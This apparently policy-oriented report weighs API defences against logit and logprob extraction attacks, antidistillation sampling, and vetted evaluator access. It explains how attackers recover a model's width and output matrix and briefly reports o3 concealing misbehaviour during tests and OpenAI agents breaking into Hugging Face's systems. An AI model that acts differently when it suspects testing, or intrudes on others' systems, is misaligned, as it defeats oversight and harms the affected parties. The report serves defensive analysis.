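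### Separating logit bias from logprobs

Carlini and colleagues report that their attack costs about a tenth as much when the user can combine logit bias with logprobs. Forbidding the combination would therefore raise the estimated cost of extracting one GPT-3.5-turbo output matrix from $8,000 to roughly $80,000, and the cost of extracting babbage's from $12 to about $120.

In principle, the slow search with logit bias alone is still enough. Each reply reveals only which token scored highest after the bias was applied, or about 8 bits if the attacker biases 300 tokens at once. The researchers calculate that if the logits were independent, any attack of this kind would need about three requests per logit to match the accuracy of their best method, which needs 3.7. But real logits are not independent, and the subspace shortcut that Finlayson and colleagues found cuts the requests for each further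 vector by a factor of about 24.

OpenAI responded by stopping logit bias from affecting the top logprobs. For this to work, the interface must also withhold the logprob of any token the user has forced. Otherwise, a user can still read the original logprobs one token at a time.

Separating the two features barely affects confidence scores, graded verdicts or change tracking. But it hinders researchers who use logit bias to look up the probabilities of particular rare words, such as "water" in the pillow experiment, and customers who want to run the subspace test.

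### A list of banned tokens

Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens the model can't output. Developers could still block offensive words, but they couldn't make a word slightly more likely or use proxy tuning.

The researchers write that a list of this kind would prevent their attack, but the attack can still work if the server calculates the logprobs after applying the ban. Suppose a user bans "roof". The other tokens share the probability that "roof" had, so the logprob of "sofa" rises from −0.4402 to −0.4076. The user can then calculate that "roof" had a probability of 1 − e^(−0.0326), or 0.032. This is essentially the researchers' K = 1 method with a slightly stronger signal.

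The server should therefore calculate logprobs before applying the ban. Even then, a user at temperature 0 can ban the top token, see which one replaces it, and repeat to work down the ranking. A limit of 300 banned tokens, the number OpenAI allowed for logit bias, would stop this process long before it revealed the width of a large model.

### Query limits

An attacker needs the logits of at least d tokens for each prompt, so a provider could limit the number of requests that use logit bias on the same prompt. With five logprobs per request, hiding any width up to 4,096 means a limit of about 820 requests per prompt. The provider can't base the limit on the model's true width, because the limit would then reveal it. The provider also has to store every prompt and compare prompts across customers, since an attacker can spread the requests over many accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that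 this tracking could create serious privacy risks.

Simple limits on each account have the same weakness. Finding the width of GPT-3.5-turbo took up to 40 million requests. One account limited to 10,000 requests a day would need 11 years to send that many, but the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found in the distillation campaigns could do it in four hours. Providers can look for suspicious patterns instead, though attackers have often evaded such detectors.

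A daily limit on requests would hardly affect someone who checks a model for changes once an hour, but it would seriously hinder research on rare behaviour. The forecasting study of dangerous substances used 1.9 million requests, which would take one account 190 days at 10,000 a day.

### Changing the output layer

The attack relies on the output matrix having far fewer columns than rows. A provider could change this by adding a non-linear layer, wider than the vocabulary, between the hidden vector and the logits. But with a vocabulary of 100,000, the final matrix alone would hold more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary output matrix with a width of 4,096.

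Carlini and colleagues also describe a way to disguise the width without retraining the model. The provider adds extra columns to the output matrix and feeds them random numbers too small to affect the text noticeably. This made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. An attacker still recovers the real directions along with the false ones, so the method doesn't protect the output matrix itself. If the server draws new random numbers for each request, averaging the outputs from repeated prompts should also shrink the false directions and make them easier to identify.

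### Whether any fix is both easy and harmless

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that no obvious fix was both easy and harmless to users. Restricting logprobs still allows the slow attack, removing logit bias takes away a useful tool, and changing the architecture requires training a new model.

Nobody has found a way to offer unrestricted logit bias without exposing the logits. But many uses of short lists of token probabilities don't need logit bias, and a capped list of banned tokens would be enough for developers who only want to block words. Customers also have less need for the subspace test now that cheaper tests exist. Those who still lose out are mostly developers who steer a model's output and researchers who study unlikely words.

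### Antidistillation sampling

None of these measures stops a competitor from training on a model's text. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) points out that a defence against this kind of copying has to change the text itself, which risks making it less natural.

In antidistillation sampling, the server changes the probabilities it uses to choose each token. Savani and colleagues use a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and make two copies of it, one slightly worse at a set of problems and one slightly better. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the better copy, training on that token would probably harm a student. At each step, the server adds a multiple of this difference to the teacher's logprobs before sampling. The text stays fairly likely under the original model but contains more tokens that are bad for students.

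The test used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. The student came from a different model family than the stand-in. The teacher scored 72% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a student trained on its ordinary output scored up to 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 4 percentage points and the student's to as low as 40%. Raising the temperature enough to reduce the teacher's score by the same amount left the student at about 52%. In another comparison, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%.

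The method roughly doubled the computation in these tests, because for every token the server also ran two copies of a stand-in about half the teacher's size. A smaller stand-in would need less computation. A four-point drop is also large for a company whose customers choose between models on small differences in ability.

Later work found other drawbacks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the altered reasoning often became ungrammatical, contained nonsense tokens or got stuck in loops. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) found that stronger protection often made the text noticeably less natural. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning instead of altering the sampling, and reports that this harmed stronger student models more than weaker ones, which would be useful against a well-equipped rival. But companies that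 already hide their models' reasoning traces have less need for any of these methods.

### What altered sampling does to published logprobs

A provider that alters its sampling has to decide which logprobs to publish. If antidistillation sampling raises the logit of "couch" by 1 in the four-token example, the model writes "couch" 46% of the time instead of 24%. The interface could return the original logprob of −1.44 or the adjusted one of −0.78.

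The original logprob describes the model correctly but misleads users about what the service writes. A user who trusted it would expect about 237 "couch" responses out of 1,000 and get about 458. A forecast of harmful behaviour based on it would be wrong for the same reason. Releasing the original logprobs would also weaken the defence, because a distiller could train on them instead of on the altered choice of tokens.

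The adjusted logprobs match the service's behaviour, so a safety researcher could still use them to estimate how often it writes something harmful. But someone studying what the model has learned would also be measuring the effects of the defence. A test for changes would also raise an alarm whenever the provider adjusted the strength of the defence.

Noise raises the same problem. In Boyle and colleagues' scheme, the server samples from the noisy logits, so the published numbers would match the text. Adding noise only to the published numbers would not affect the quality of the text, but it would give customers wrong probabilities. Either way, researchers need to know whether the provider has altered the numbers, and roughly by how much.

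### Vetted access in 2026

Vetted access lets a provider give accurate token probabilities to only a few people. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, from lowest to highest: text alone, logprobs and logits, and full access to the model's internals. Evaluators can measure performance more accurately with logprobs and logits than by sampling. They could also use them to work out a model's width, but the researchers think companies can manage such risks with temporary accounts, access logs, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the company's servers.

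The programmes open to a wide range of academics in 2026 do not offer this kind of access; they only make ordinary access cheaper. OpenAI offers people at universities, research organisations and nonprofits up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months and only for models that are already public, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. In July, it announced free use of ChatGPT's advanced features for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

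Much deeper access goes to a handful of organisations. A Reuters story from October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, describes three tiers at Anthropic:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
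- Those in the third tier have similar publishing rights and access much like an employee's. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have company computers, office space and access to internal systems.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what they evaluate. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports.

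The reported terms don't mention token probabilities, but an evaluator who can run a checkpoint can presumably compute them. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule that METR may not see the model's architecture, since a few thousand full probability vectors would reveal the model's width. Anthropic would have to rely on METR's promises or return only short lists of token probabilities.

Evaluators often want more than token probabilities. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. In one experiment, researchers removed the passages in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which access to logprobs alone would not have allowed.

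A company can also publish results calculated from the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time. Averages like these reveal little that an attacker could use, but outsiders can't check them or choose the test.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators access to the logits of their most powerful models, where appropriate. Under Appendix 3.4, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, teams that evaluate a model must have adequate access to it, including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients and "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)". Appendix 3.5 gives independent external evaluators adequate access on the same terms.

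Apollo Research describes the list in Appendix 3.4 as a standard for in-house evaluators, while the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) applies it to outside evaluators too. The text supports the second reading, because Appendix 3.5 refers back to Appendix 3.4.

A company still has considerable freedom. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company could argue that a particular test doesn't need logits. The company must also consider the security risks of deeper access. It doesn't have to use outside evaluators if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators must have relevant expertise, good information security and, if they need confidential material, an agreement to protect it. The rules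 give no rights to a linguist, a customer or a newspaper that wants to check a model for copied text.

### Objections to vetting

Vetting is slow, and the time left for testing can be short. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A long approval process may make sense for people who want full vectors from an unreleased model, but it seems excessive for a researcher who wants 20 logprobs from a model already on sale.

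The system also favours people the companies know. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent safety research. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* reports their complaint that only a fairly small group, chosen by the companies, had legal permission to test models already in use. Others risked losing their accounts, and ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* describes the resulting "chilling effect". The 2026 agreements give the chosen group much more access but add few people to it.

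The most serious objection is that companies choose who assesses them. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can often approve individual members of assessors' teams and decide which employees they may speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read internal company messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

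Publication rights can reduce this problem. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. An evaluator also needs to test a model without the company watching. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation without this privacy. The EU's Code forbids companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without permission. Neither safeguard helps critics the company never gave access to.

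### The options compared

Every form of release in the table except published averages is assumed to include the model's text, which can still be used for distillation and can still contain memorised passages.

| Form of release | Research uses kept | Further risks left |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence, repeated sampling, some tests for model changes | Few beyond those of the text |
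| Text with free logit bias | The same, plus slow measurement of chosen tokens | Slow recovery of full vectors and the output matrix |
| Top logprob only, no logit bias | Yes-or-no error checks, basic change tracking | Very little about the weights |
| Top 20 logprobs, calculated before any bias or ban, with forced tokens left out | Confidence scores, graded verdicts, error checks, change tracking | The number format, and an unknown gain for distillers |
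| Top 20 logprobs with keyed noise | Averages over many prompts, large differences between answers | An unknown gain for distillers, and false confidence if users don't know about the noise |
| Top 20 logprobs with free logit bias | All the uses of a short list, plus rare words and the subspace test | Cheap recovery of the width and output matrix, and of some hidden prompts |
| Prompt scoring | Perplexity, sentence comparisons, rare behaviour, checks for copied text | Guessing short secrets, and help with on-policy distillation |
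| Full vectors for everyone | Nearly all uses that don't need the model's internals | The width, the output matrix, hidden prompts and easier distillation |
| Full vectors and prompt scoring for vetted users | Calibration and rare behaviour in the newest models | Leaks by evaluators, and control by the company over who takes part |
| Averages published by the provider | Broad comparisons between models | Selective or mistaken reporting that outsiders can't check |
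| Public weights | All of these uses, plus work on the model's internals | Retraining for misuse, with no way to monitor users or withdraw the model |
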